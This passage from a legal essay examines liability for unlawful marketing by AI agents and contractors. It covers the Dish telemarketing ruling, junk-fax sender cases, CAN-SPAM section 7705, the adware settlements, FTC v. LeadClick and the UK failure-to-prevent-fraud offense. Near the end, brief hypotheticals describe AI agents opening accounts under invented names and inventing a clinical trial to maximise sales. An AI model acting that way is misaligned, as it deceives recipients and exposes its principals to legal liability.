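The FTC's rule also punishes anyone who gives substantial assistance to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, of its violations. The court reversed one finding of liability against Dish under this provision because the law treats a company and its agents as one entity, so Dish could not assist its own agents. The provision still covers outsiders, and it might apply to a company that supplied a telemarketer with AI calling software and deliberately avoided learning of its violations.

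### From $660 billion to $210 million

The FTC's rule allowed a maximum of $10,000 per violation, or $660 billion for 66 million calls. Dish argued that such maximums were unconstitutional. Easterbrook answered that $10,000 is a normal penalty for one intentional wrong, and that Dish could hardly complain about the total when it had committed so many. An award of $660 billion would have been impossible to justify, but the trial judge had awarded about $4 per call.

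Dish also argued that failing to coordinate its lists was one continuing violation, which the statute would punish by the day. At $10,000 a day, Dish would have owed at most $3.65 million a year for that failure. The court held that each forbidden call is a separate violation. The distinction would matter even more for AI agents, which could make a million calls in an afternoon.

The appeals court nevertheless threw out the $280 million award, because the trial judge had based it entirely on Dish's ability to pay and set it at 20 percent of a year's profits. The FTC Act requires judges to consider ability to pay, but along with culpability, past conduct and other factors. The TCPA doesn't list ability to pay, and of the state laws involved, only one of California's does. Civil damages and penalties are usually based on the harm done. Easterbrook told the trial court to start from harm and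 "then add an appropriate multiplier", as antitrust law does by tripling damages, to account for the many violators who escape punishment. If an unwanted call does even $1 of harm, an award of $4 per call would probably be within constitutional limits.

The parties settled later in 2020, before the trial judge had applied that instruction. According to the Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*, the company paid $126 million to the United States and $84 million to the four states, and agreed not to contest its liability. It also had to submit compliance materials twice a year until 2027. The settlement was three-quarters of the original award, or about $3.20 per violation. It was the largest civil penalty ever paid for telemarketing violations under the FTC Act, but it came eleven years after the government sued.

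### Synthetic voices and less deference to the FCC

In February 2024 the FCC ruled, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), that the Act's limits on artificial voices apply to AI-generated human voices. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), a seller therefore needs written consent before anyone makes a sales call with such a voice, unless an exemption applies. The rule holds even if a live person controls the voice and appears to be speaking. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to let political organizations use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

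The FCC's interpretations carry less weight than they once did. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that they do not bind federal trial judges in civil enforcement cases. Judges must interpret the law themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

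The ruling on AI voices should survive this fairly easily, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a post on the law blog TCPAWorld, likewise argues that callers still need consent. The FCC's reading of "on behalf of" is less secure. The 2013 majority admitted that the do-not-call section might go beyond agency law, but rejected that broader reading mainly because of the FCC's own regulations and procedures. A judge who interprets the statute independently has much less reason to give those weight.

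But courts have been slow to adopt Pai's reading. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, in *Rachel Soale v. eXp Realty LLC*, still described a seller's vicarious liability in terms of federal agency law, citing a Supreme Court decision. Judges have disagreed more over whether a text message counts as a "telephone call" in the do-not-call section. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Message Received* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania federal court held in June 2026 that it does. The Seventh Circuit soon held the opposite, and WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) expects this to give businesses a significant defense.

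Recent plaintiffs have often struggled to connect a call to the seller. In a Texas case, a man who kept getting calls about solar panels pretended to be interested to find out who was behind them. The judge dismissed his suit in March 2026 because he had not plausibly alleged that the unidentified callers were agents of the company he sued, according to Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026). Another plaintiff argued that callers would hardly send people to a company's website unless the company had encouraged them. The court rejected this argument because apparent authority requires some sign from the company itself, according to TCPAWorld's *defendant and or its agents is not enough* (2026). Pai had made the same objection to the 2013 guidance.

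Ratification can fail as well. TCPAWorld's *REFUNDED AND DISMISSED* (2026) describes a case in which an insurer sent a refund to a customer it had gained through the disputed calls. The judge held that the refund ended the ratification claim, even though the customer had never signed the check. If other courts agree, a seller could refund the few people who sue and keep what everyone else paid.

Judges do not yet seem to have decided who is liable for an AI agent's calls. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in Texas that accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated telemarketing to find clients. So far these are only allegations.

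### Which reading catches the supplement seller

Suppose the supplement operator's AI agents had phoned the million strangers in synthetic voices, without consent, and some of the numbers had been on the Do Not Call registry. The operator would have initiated the calls, but whether the seller is also liable depends on how the law is read. The case of the tea company, which hired nobody but profited from an operator's unauthorized campaign, shows how far each reading extends.

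| Reading | Seller, synthetic-voice rule | Seller, do-not-call rule | Tea company, do-not-call rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the caller is liable (Dish's first position) | No | No | No |
| Agency law (FCC majority) | Probably | Probably | Only if it ratified the calls |
| Pai's dissent | Probably, under agency law | Yes | Probably |
| Benefit is enough (Justice Department, FTC and states) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

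Under the rules in the do-not-call columns, a company could still avoid liability by proving due care, but the supplement seller could not prove it because it never asked how the operator would find customers.

The wider readings of the do-not-call rule would help recipients less than they appear to in the table. If the agents called each person only once, nobody could bring a private do-not-call suit under any reading, because the Act requires more than one call. Recipients would have to sue under the synthetic-voice rule, to which Pai and the majority both apply agency law. Only the Justice Department's approach would make the seller liable under that rule without evidence about its relationship with the operator.

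"Probably" in the agency rows depends on a judge accepting the FCC's view that hiring a telemarketer is enough. A judge who reasoned as the Ohio court did would ask who chose the phone numbers, see that the operator did, and find the seller not liable. One who followed the Dish decision would look for a contractual right to set rules, and for evidence that the seller had learned of the violations and kept accepting orders. That contractual right may be missing, since the seller's agreement may set only a price and a delivery date. Dish's detailed rulebook helped make it liable, so under a strict control test a seller is safer if it pays a lump sum and supervises nothing. In 2013 the FCC tried to remove that advantage by counting a seller's power to supervise even if the seller never uses it, but judges are free to ignore the paragraphs in which it did so.

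## Junk faxes: liability for being advertised, and the danger of framing

The TCPA also bans most unsolicited fax advertisements, and for a while its fax rules came very close to a pure beneficiary rule. In 2006 the FCC defined the "sender" of a fax as the person "on whose behalf" someone sends it "or whose goods or services are advertised or promoted" in it. Read literally, the second half makes a business liable for being advertised, no matter who sent the fax or why.

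The sender owes $500 per fax, and a judge may triple that for a willful or knowing violation. The recipient doesn't have to prove any loss. Congress objected to fax advertising because it made recipients pay for part of the advertising and tied up their machines.

The FCC may not have meant to make businesses liable merely for being advertised. Since 1995 it had held responsible those "on whose behalf" a company transmits faxes. Its 2006 order repeated that phrase and added that "in most instances" this would be the business advertised, which implies that sometimes it would not be. In *FDS Restaurant, Inc. v. All Plumbing Inc* (2020), the D.C. Court of Appeals speculated that somebody had written "or" where the FCC meant "and".

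### Five businesses and one faxer

Several of the leading cases involve the same fax company, Business to Business Solutions, or B2B. The company was one woman, Caroline Abraham, who worked from her home in Brooklyn with help from a Romanian company whose salesmen used false names. B2B kept logs of its transmissions on a hard drive, and lawyers for the recipients used those logs to sue B2B's customers.

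The recipients won their broadest victory in the Sixth Circuit's *Imhoff Investment, L.L.C. v. Alfoccino, Inc* (2015). Tony Shushtari, who handled marketing for a restaurant business with two locations, hired B2B because it charged less than his usual fax company. He ordered 20,000 faxes, and B2B completed 13,980 of them, using a purchased list of numbers. Shushtari assumed that B2B had the recipients' permission, as his usual company said it did. "I was naïve maybe," he testified. At $500 each, the faxes exposed the business to nearly $7 million in damages.

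The court held that the advertised business is the sender and can be directly liable, so the recipients did not have to prove that the business controlled B2B. The judges relied partly on a 2014 letter in which the FCC explained that its Dish ruling, which made sellers liable for telemarketers' calls only under agency law, did not apply to faxes. They also noted that the FCC had never explained why it treated faxes and calls differently.

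In *Palm Beach Golf v. Sarris* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit applied the FCC's older formula because the fax was sent in 2005, before the new definition existed. A dental practice had given its marketing manager "free rein", and the manager hired B2B, which sent 7,085 faxes for $420. One went to a golf shop, where no one remembered seeing it. The court thought a jury could decide from these facts whether B2B had sent the fax on the practice's behalf, even though it was unclear whether the practice had approved the final advertisement.

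The court did not announce a test, but later judges built one from its reasoning. They ask who controlled the content, who approved the final draft, what the contract allowed, how the business paid and whether it took any steps to obey the law. The Sixth Circuit, which used these factors for faxes sent before the 2006 definition took effect, called the approach a middle ground between strict liability and agency law. The advertised business can still lose under the Eleventh Circuit's approach. According to Carlton Fields' *Florida State Court Holds Pizzerias Liable Under TCPA for Third-Party Fax Blasts*, a Florida appeals court relied on the golf shop's case in ruling against the pizzerias.

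The Seventh Circuit went the other way in *Bridgeview v. Clark* in 2016. Jerry Clark, who owned a small hearing business in Terre Haute, Indiana, told B2B to send about 100 faxes within 20 miles, but it sent 4,849 across three states. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Examines Agency Authority in TCPA Junk Fax Cases* (2016) reports that the court found no sign that Clark had authorized the distant faxes, whether by his instructions, by implication or by giving B2B the impression that he agreed. Clark still had to pay $16,000 for the nearby faxes he had ordered, which went to 32 recipients, according to Midpage's *Bridgeview Health Care Center v. Clark*. Liability for every fax would have cost him more than $2.4 million.

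Three months later, in *Paldo Sign & Display Co. v. Wagener Equities, Inc.* (2016), the Seventh Circuit decided a case in which the customer had approved nothing. Daniel Wagener, whose company dealt in commercial real estate, disliked B2B's sample advertisements and asked to see a new one, along with a list of recipients. B2B showed him neither and faxed his rough draft to 10,145 numbers. An employee had mailed B2B a check by mistake, and Wagener's bank stopped it. He faced more than $5 million in damages, but the jury found that he had not authorized the faxes, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

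The defendant in a 2018 case had even less to do with the faxes. Manatt's *Court Holds Olive Garden Not Liable for ‘Never-Ending’ Faxes* describes how a firm that arranged wellness talks for companies discussed a partnership with Darden, which owned Olive Garden. They discussed only email marketing and never reached an agreement, but the firm faxed out flyers with the Olive Garden logo. The Seventh Circuit held that Darden was not the sender, because it did not know that anyone was using its logo in a fax.

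Even the Sixth Circuit retreated in 2018, when it refused to hold drug manufacturers liable for faxes that a wholesaler had sent, without their knowledge, to advertise their drugs. It distinguished *Imhoff* because the restaurant in that case had hired the faxer. Briones and Morales (2020) report in *TCPA Litigation Update* that the court went further in 2020 and required "some level of knowledge" that a fax had gone out. That means knowledge of the fax, which is easier to prove than knowledge that the fax was illegal.

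The D.C. judges, who ruled three months before that last decision, reviewed the earlier federal appeals cases and concluded that the middle-ground factors were the ones agency law already used. In their case, All Plumbing had given B2B a written order for 5,000 faxes to northern Virginia for $350. B2B sent 10,281, about half of them to Washington, and an All Plumbing employee paid $578 without being able to say why the price had risen. A Washington restaurant that received one of the faxes lost its case because the order covered only Virginia.

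The outcome is easy to defend under agency law, but it is troubling that All Plumbing paid B2B $228 more than the agreed price and got about twice the advertising. A less innocent business could write a narrow order, hire a faxer known for exceeding its orders, and keep the resulting sales. Clark's arrangement would be even easier to copy, since his instructions were only spoken, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Bridgeview Health Care Center, Ltd. v. Clark* (2016).

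### The FCC bureau's 2020 ruling

In 2019 Akin Gump, a law firm that defends companies in TCPA suits, asked the FCC to clarify who the sender is when a faxer deceives the advertiser that hired it. An FCC bureau answered in the *Declaratory Ruling* (2020) that the faxer is the only sender if its fraud or deception leaves the advertiser unable to control the campaign or prevent violations. The ruling's example is a faxer that wins a customer by falsely claiming to have the recipients' consent.

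The bureau reasoned that a faxer who deceives an advertiser is acting against the advertiser's interests, so the faxes are not "on behalf of" the advertiser in any reasonable sense. Making the advertiser pay for violations it cannot prevent would also give faxers less reason to obey the law, and fraudsters might "frame" advertisers. The bureau rejected a proposal to hold advertisers liable whenever the faxes would not have been sent without their conduct, because advertisers would then nearly always have to pay, which it did not consider "equitable".

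The point about faxers' incentives assumes that the faxer has something to lose, but a woman working from home under several business names may not. In 2013 the FCC took the opposite view of telephone calls, favoring liability for sellers partly because telemarketers often cannot pay.

The ruling makes an exception for an advertiser that knows of its faxer's continuing violations and does nothing to stop them. Such an advertiser can no longer claim that the faxer deceived it, and may be liable. This works reasonably well for a fax campaign that runs for weeks, but an AI agent might finish sending a million messages before the first complaint reaches the client.

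The bureau's rule would not help the supplement seller, because the seller never asked about consent and nobody lied to it. The restaurant in *Imhoff* would probably have the same problem, since none of the documents B2B produced contained any claim about permission. But a seller that asks one question about consent and receives a false written assurance is in a much better position, at least until complaints arrive. Operators would soon learn to offer such assurances to every client.

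Judges have also had more freedom to disagree with the bureau since the Supreme Court's *McLaughlin* decision. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC’s Power* (2025) describes the decision as changing how courts treat the FCC's rules as well as its orders. The 2006 definition of "sender" is therefore open to challenge too.

### When a rival runs the agents

Suppose that a rival of the supplement seller pays the operator $5,000. The operator's agents send 1,000,000 unlawful messages praising the seller's products and linking to its real website. The seller knows nothing about it and fills the orders that come in. The argument that a beneficiary penalty would encourage this has four premises:

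1. The law decides who must pay by looking at whom the messages advertise, or who profited from them, and not at who ordered them.
2. A rival can advertise the seller, and bring it profit, without its help.
3. The penalty costs the seller more than it earns from the extra sales.
4. The rival gains enough from the seller's loss to cover the price of the messages and the risk of getting caught.

If all four are true, the rule gives the rival a reason to send unlawful messages that it would otherwise have no reason to send. The rule might then increase the number of such messages, which is worse than merely punishing the wrong person.

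The fax courts avoided the conclusion by rejecting the rule in the first premise. If a plaintiff has to show authorization, a rival trying to frame a company must also forge evidence of an order, which is harder than copying a logo. The second premise is hard to dispute, and AI agents make it more plausible because they can write convincing advertisements for any company with a website.

The other two depend on money. As before, the million messages earn the seller $50,000 in profit and do $200,000 of harm to the recipients. The table assumes that a court always blames the seller and never finds the rival.

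| Penalty on the seller | Seller's bill | Seller's loss after the extra profit | Share of that loss the rival must gain to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its profit from the messages | $50,000 | None | Framing cannot pay |
| The harm to recipients | $200,000 | $150,000 | 1 in 30 |
| $4 a message, the first award in the Dish case | $4 million | $3.95 million | 1 in 790 |

At the fax law's $500 per message, a million messages would make the seller liable for $500 million, far more than it could pay. The rival could ruin the seller with many fewer. A thousand messages would cost the rival $5 and expose the seller to $500,000 in damages. B2B actually charged more, about six cents a fax for the dental practice, but the damages were still more than 8,000 times the price.

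How much of the seller's loss reaches the rival depends on the market. If the two are the only supplement shops serving a town, the rival might gain a large part of it. If the seller has 50 similar competitors and each picks up 1/50 of the loss, framing doesn't pay when the penalty equals the harm, but it still pays when the penalty is $4 a message.

The danger to a framed seller also depends on how often courts wrongly blame it. If they did so one time in four, its average bill under the harm-based penalty would be $50,000, which would only cancel out its extra profit. At $4 a message, it would break even or better on average only if courts blamed it at most one time in 80. A rival could do more damage by writing messages so irritating that they sell nothing, leaving the seller no extra profit to offset the penalty. Even then, the seller would owe nothing if the penalty were limited to its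 profit, although it might still have to pay a lawyer and repair its reputation.

The rival also takes a risk. Suppose it gains a tenth of the seller's $150,000 loss and is $10,000 ahead after paying the operator. A one-in-20 chance of having to pay $200,000 itself would cancel out that gain. The operator knows who hired it and could tell investigators or blackmail the rival.

None of the fax decisions described here involved a rival trying to ruin a competitor. The judges were arguing from a hypothetical. The actual cases involved a contractor that sent more than its customers had ordered and a firm that used a famous logo to promote itself. The objection would be stronger with evidence that people frame competitors when a penalty makes it worthwhile, and the best place to look for that evidence is outside the law.

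### Link spam

Google ranks web pages partly by the links that other sites make to them, so some businesses pay for links from worthless sites. Google can see which site gains from the links but usually not who paid for them, which resembles unlawful advertising with a hidden client. In April 2012 it began to penalize the apparent beneficiary. A change to its ranking system, known as Penguin, lowered the position of sites that Google judged to have broken its rules, including those against buying links.

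Rivals could also buy bad links to a competitor's site. Search marketers called this negative SEO, and freelancers sold it online. Google had told site owners that competitors could do almost nothing to harm their ranking. Around the time of Penguin, it weakened this to say that it works hard to prevent such harm. It is hard to know how many attacks succeeded, because sites that had bought their own bad links had a reason to blame competitors.

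In October 2012 Google introduced a disavow tool, which lets site owners upload a list of links they want Google to ignore. This gave framed sites a remedy, but only if they noticed the attack and could tell good links from bad ones. Google warned that careless use could hurt a site's ranking. Recovery could be slow, because Google updated Penguin's list of affected sites only occasionally, and nearly two years passed between the last two updates.

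Google didn't have to decide whether an owner who disavowed links was telling the truth, because disavowing them removed their benefit whether the owner had bought them or been framed. A court could similarly let the supplement seller disown the rival's campaign by reporting it and handing over the profit from the resulting orders. If the seller wanted to keep the money, its denial would be less believable. But this rule would be too generous to a seller that had ordered the messages, since it would lose only its profit if caught and would keep everything if not.

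In September 2016 Google announced that its Penguin algorithm would devalue spam links instead of demoting the whole site, and would update continuously. In 2022 it said its newer systems also neutralize spam links. A business that buys bad links to a competitor's site, or to its own, now mostly wastes its money. Google says most sites don't need the disavow tool.

Google's experience supports the top row of the table, where taking away the gain leaves a framer with nothing to win. But Google can ignore a link before it affects anyone's ranking, while a court cannot give a million people back the time they spent on unwanted messages. Google has also kept penalties. Its reviewers can take manual action against a site over links they consider manipulative, and the owner can then ask for reconsideration.

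### Punishing people without fault

Strict liability for advertisers would be open to objection even without any framing. Wagener would have owed $5 million for an advertisement he had asked to check and never saw. Fax damages also now bear little relation to the harm. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Craftwood II v. Generac Power Sys* (2023) that many or most faxes arrive as email and use no paper or ink, yet each still carries $500 in damages. It added that some of its earlier opinions had criticized junk-fax suits as a way for lawyers to earn large fees, often at the expense of small businesses.

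The usual defense of strict liability is that somebody innocent must bear the loss. The golf shop did nothing wrong either, and unlike Shushtari, who chose B2B for its price, it had not chosen to do business with the company. If cheap faxers charge less because they don't get consent, their customers profit from that whether or not they know it. Holding customers liable makes careless faxers more expensive to hire, and customers can protect themselves by paying for more careful ones. Employers are already liable for their employees' wrongs for similar reasons.

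This defense covers people who hired somebody. It is hard to extend to Darden or the drug manufacturers, who could not have avoided the faxes by choosing more carefully because they had not chosen a faxer. Courts in fax cases have drawn roughly this line. Clark had to pay damages for the faxes he ordered, but not for the rest. The recipients did not need to prove that he knew the faxes were illegal, since knowledge matters only for tripling the damages.

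If only those who hired the sender are liable, the recipient still has to prove that they did. The D.C. trial judge made the recipient, a restaurant, show that its fax fell within All Plumbing's order. The restaurant could try only because B2B's hard drive and All Plumbing's written instructions had survived. Someone who gets a message from an AI agent will rarely have either kind of record.

A legislature could instead presume that a business ordered any advertising that promotes it, and let the business prove otherwise. Wagener could have pointed to the stopped check, and Darden to its letter demanding that the wellness firm stop using the logo and to the permanent injunction it won by suing for trademark infringement. A band whose fan promoted its album would have much less evidence, because it is hard to prove that nobody gave an order. Its best evidence might be how quickly it objected,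 but it can object only after learning of the messages.

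## Email spam, adware and fraud: liability for gains one should have stopped

A business may be unable to prove that it never ordered an advertisement, but it can usually show what it did after learning of the ad. Some laws therefore penalize a beneficiary only if it knew, or should have known, of the unlawful act and took no reasonable action. Such a law would spare the band whose fan promoted its album, as long as the band had no reason to suspect anything, but the supplement seller could no longer protect itself by asking no questions.

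### Section 7705 of the CAN-SPAM Act

Congress wrote a rule of this kind for email in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, now in the U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). Congress estimated at the time that unsolicited advertising made up more than half of all email, up from 7 percent in 2001.

The Act allows a business to send unsolicited advertising by email if it identifies itself truthfully, avoids misleading subject lines, includes a postal address and a way to opt out, and stops within ten business days of being asked. If the supplement operator's agents had sent honest emails, the recipients' lack of consent would not have made the emails unlawful.

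Section 7705 applies only to emails with false or misleading headers. A header is the source, destination and routing information attached to an email. Even a technically accurate header is misleading if the sender got the email address under false pretenses, so an AI agent that opens 500 accounts in invented names and advertises from them would break the rule. Suppose that the supplement operator's agents did this. The seller would then violate section 7705 if three things were true:

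1. It knew, or "should have known in the ordinary course" of its business, that such emails were promoting its goods.
2. It received an economic benefit from the promotion, or expected one.
3. It took no reasonable action to prevent the emails, or to detect them and report them to the FTC.

Read strictly, the first condition requires that the seller had reason to know about the false headers, not just the email campaign. Sellers rarely look at headers, but a few hundred complaints from people whose replies had bounced would be a reason to look. The words "in the ordinary course" should protect the band, which has no marketing department. They might also protect a whole trade in which nobody checks, since a seller could argue that ordinary supplement companies do not audit their marketers. A judge would then have to decide whether "ordinary" describes what such companies do or what they ought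 to do.

The second condition also covers a seller whose emails sold nothing, as long as it had expected to profit from them.

Under the third condition, a business appears to be safe if it made a reasonable attempt to prevent the emails, even one that failed, or if it found the emails and reported them. A seller framed by a rival could therefore protect itself by reporting the rival's campaign, and still keep the profit from the extra orders. A seller that ordered the emails itself could also gain protection by reporting them as somebody else's work.

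The Act treats suppliers more leniently. A company that provides goods or services to the seller, such as the firm that ships the bottles, is generally liable only if it actually knows, not merely should have known, that emails with false headers are promoting the goods, and if it gains or expects to gain from the promotion. A supplier that owns more than half of the seller's business is liable even without that knowledge. An AI developer that sold the seller a subscription would count as a supplier, so knowing in general that some customers send spam would not make it liable.

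Only the FTC can enforce section 7705 against most businesses, while other regulators enforce it against banks, airlines and a few other industries. State attorneys general and email providers can sue under other parts of the Act, but not under section 7705. Recipients cannot sue under the Act.

### Paying for an email counts as sending it

A client can also be liable under the Act more directly. A person "initiates" an email by sending it or by "procuring" it, which means intentionally paying or inducing someone else to send it on their behalf. Several people can initiate the same email. Unlike in telemarketing law as the FCC reads it, a seller that pays for an email campaign initiates the emails along with the operator, whether or not it controls how the operator works.

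The definition of "sender" is narrower. It covers a person who initiates an email "and" whose product the email promotes, so the band in the earlier example is not the sender of its fan's emails. The FCC's rule on faxes uses "or" instead of "and".

What a plaintiff must prove about the seller's knowledge depends on who is suing:

- The basic ban on false headers does not mention knowledge, so the FTC can seek an order against a paying client that knew nothing about the headers.
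- A state that wants damages must show that the seller knew of the violation, or that the circumstances made it obvious.
- An email provider must show that the seller knew the operator was engaged in a pattern of violations, or consciously avoided knowing.

A state can claim up to $250 in damages for each email with a false header sent to one of its residents. If 100,000 of the million recipients lived in one state, the seller would face up to $25 million, and a judge could triple that if the violation was willful or the operator had used automated tools to open the accounts. A judge may reduce the award for a seller that took commercially reasonable precautions.

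The seller's best reply would be that it paid $5,000 for customers, not for emails. If the contract left the method to the operator, the seller may not have intentionally paid anyone to send email. Section 7705 is most useful in that situation because it covers a business that merely allows the promotion.

### Priceline, Travelocity and Cingular

New York applied a similar idea to adware (software that displays advertisements) without a statute written for the purpose. In April 2006 the state's attorney general sued DirectRevenue, alleging that its adware had reached millions of computers without adequate notice or consent. According to the state's account, reprinted in Government Technology, the software also tracked the websites people visited, collected what they typed into forms and was hard to remove.

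Priceline, Travelocity and Cingular Wireless were among the companies that had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on advertisements through DirectRevenue, according to E-Commerce Times' *Priceline, Travelocity, Cingular Pay Small Change to Settle Adware Case*. They had not installed anything on anyone's computer themselves. MediaPost's *Priceline, Travelocity, Cingular Fined For Adware* reports that Priceline settled in October 2006, Travelocity in December and Cingular in January 2007, when the state announced all three agreements. The attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, said advertisers could no longer escape liability by "turning a blind eye" or by buying through intermediaries.

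In settlements over adware advertising, Priceline and Cingular each paid $35,000 and Travelocity paid $30,000. According to Olshan's *Marketers Need to Beware of Adware*, the companies could advertise only through publishers that named and described their adware, got consent before installing it, labeled each advertisement and made the software practical to remove. People who already had the software had to consent again, and the companies' affiliates had to meet the same requirements. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* reports that the companies also had to investigate before buying adware advertising and periodically check how their advertisements were reaching people. Leibowitz, then an FTC commissioner, praised the settlements because advertisers' money gave adware companies their reason to spread the software.

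The payments came to $100,000 in total, probably less than the companies had spent on the advertisements. DirectRevenue itself gave up $1.5 million in a separate settlement with the FTC. The duty to check was therefore the more important part of the New York agreements, and at least one company seems to have carried it out badly. The researcher Ben Edelman later traced a Travelocity advertisement through a chain of intermediaries to a program that was often installed without the user's consent and did not label its advertisements. One advertisement does not show how common the problem was, but Edelman had recorded many others from the same program. A company that buys through several intermediaries may not know which software displays its advertisements unless it looks for them on users' computers, as Edelman did.

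The legal basis was also weak. Goldman (2007), in *Advertisers Settle NY Anti-Adware Action*, argued that almost no law supports making advertisers liable for the venues they use, and that innocent companies may settle simply because a prosecutor is pressing them. No judge ruled on the theory. For a large company, $35,000 may be less than a few weeks of litigation would cost, so its decision to pay is little evidence that it would have lost.

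### FTC v. LeadClick Media

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a related question in *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016). LeanSpa sold weight-loss and colon-cleanse products through "free trials". According to the FTC, many customers paid $79.99 for the trial and for further monthly shipments that were hard to cancel. In September 2010 LeanSpa hired LeadClick, which managed a network of independent marketers, or affiliates. LeanSpa usually paid LeadClick $35 to $45 per sign-up, and LeadClick owed 80 to 90 percent of that to the affiliate responsible.

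Many affiliates used fake news sites, with invented reporters who claimed to have tested the products and invented readers who praised them. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites. LeadClick had not created the sites, but its employees recruited affiliates who ran them. One employee told an affiliate that claiming a loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would be "much more realistic" than claiming more.

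The court held that a company is liable for a deceptive scheme if it knows of the deception and either participates directly in the scheme or has authority to control it. The company does not have to intend to deceive anyone. LeadClick both participated and had that authority, since its contract required affiliates to submit their pages for approval. The court rejected the argument that this was liability for helping someone else's wrong, which the FTC Act does not expressly provide for. It reasoned that a company that knowingly allows a deception it could stop is itself engaging in a deceptive practice.

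LeadClick also claimed immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The court rejected the claim because LeadClick had helped develop the deceptive pages and was being held liable for its own conduct. Goldman worried in *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?* that this reasoning could let consumer-protection agencies ignore Section 230. That concern is more serious for a service that has a general power to remove content than for LeadClick, whose staff had edited the pages.

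LeadClick had to give up the $11.9 million that LeanSpa had paid it, but it may never have profited from the account. It billed LeanSpa $22 million, and if it paid its affiliates in full at the agreed rates, it sent them at least $17.6 million, or $5.7 million more than it received. LeadClick was liable because of what it knew and did, and the court did not deduct its payments to affiliates from the amount it had to give up. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the FTC's power to obtain such orders, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

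The trial judge had also ordered LeadClick's parent company, CoreLogic, to hand over $4.1 million it had received from LeadClick. CoreLogic was a relief defendant, like Sanchez-Diaz in the BMW case. The Second Circuit reversed, because CoreLogic had advanced about $13 million to pay LeadClick's bills and the transfer was a partial repayment. Section 7705 is harsher on owners. If a subsidiary violated it, a parent that wholly owned the subsidiary and ran its back office would also be liable.

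The FTC learned of LeadClick's role only while gathering evidence in its earlier case against LeanSpa, so here the client was easier to find than the middleman. MTLR's *Can the FTC Protect Us From Fake News?* points out that middlemen are still worth pursuing because they are more likely than individual affiliates to have money. The supplement operator, with its $2,000, is closer to an affiliate in this respect.

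### Britain's offense of failing to prevent fraud

The United Kingdom has gone further and made it a crime for a large organization to fail to prevent certain frauds meant to benefit it. The offense, in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, took effect on September 1, 2025. Prosecutors must prove that a person associated with the organization committed a listed fraud offense, such as dishonestly making a false representation or false accounting, and intended to benefit the organization or, in some cases, its clients. They do not have to prove that any manager ordered or knew about the fraud.

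An organization is large if it met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. A parent company's figures include its whole group. The law covers foreign companies if part of the fraud, or the resulting gain or loss, occurred in the UK. Large charities can be liable if they are incorporated, but police forces and government departments cannot, according to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024).

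The intended benefit does not have to occur. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), gives the example of a salesperson who misleads customers to earn a commission. The commission is the main motive, but earning it requires increasing the company's sales, so a court can infer an intention to benefit the company. The guidance also covers fraud that harms a competitor. A large restaurant chain could therefore be liable if its marketing contractor posted fraudulent complaints about a rival, even though the complaints advertised nobody.

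Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services "for or on behalf of" the organization. The guidance distinguishes them from those who provide services *to* the organization, such as its outside lawyers and accountants. A studio that designs the supplement seller's logo provides a service to the seller. An operator that writes to the public as the seller's marketer is probably acting on its behalf, and a subcontractor with no contract with the seller might be too. A rival's operator or a fan would not be associated with the company, so it is difficult to frame a business under this offense.

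An organization has a defense if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. Neither following the official guidance nor departing from it guarantees the outcome.

As of August 2026, Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, knew of no prosecutions or settlements under the new offense. This is not surprising, since the offense covers only conduct after it took effect and corporate investigations are slow. The firm describes a settlement under Britain's similar bribery offense that a judge approved in May 2026, eight years after the company reported itself.

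### Can an AI agent be an associated person?

An AI agent probably cannot be the associated person, because section 199 refers to "a person" and an AI agent has no legal personality. The word "agent" in the section has its older legal meaning, which the guidance describes as typically someone with authority to make contracts for the organization. Fraud also requires dishonesty, which English courts assess by considering what the individual knew or believed and how ordinary decent people would regard the conduct. The associated person would have to be the operator, or an employee who used the agent.

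Using AI to draft a false statement does not protect a person who knowingly approves it. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a profitable contract has been signed. The director knows negotiations are still going on and assumes the company can blame the software if anyone complains. WilmerHale thinks the software's role in the error would be largely irrelevant, because investigators would focus on what the director knew when approving the text.

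Liability is harder to establish if nobody read the text. Suppose the supplement operator told its agents to get as many sales as possible, and they invented a clinical trial. If the operator did not suspect this, nobody was dishonest, and the seller cannot be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that did not happen. But fraud by false representation covers a person who knows that a statement *might* be untrue. An operator that knows its agents invent facts and lets them send a million messages unread could fall within that definition if a jury also thought its conduct dishonest.

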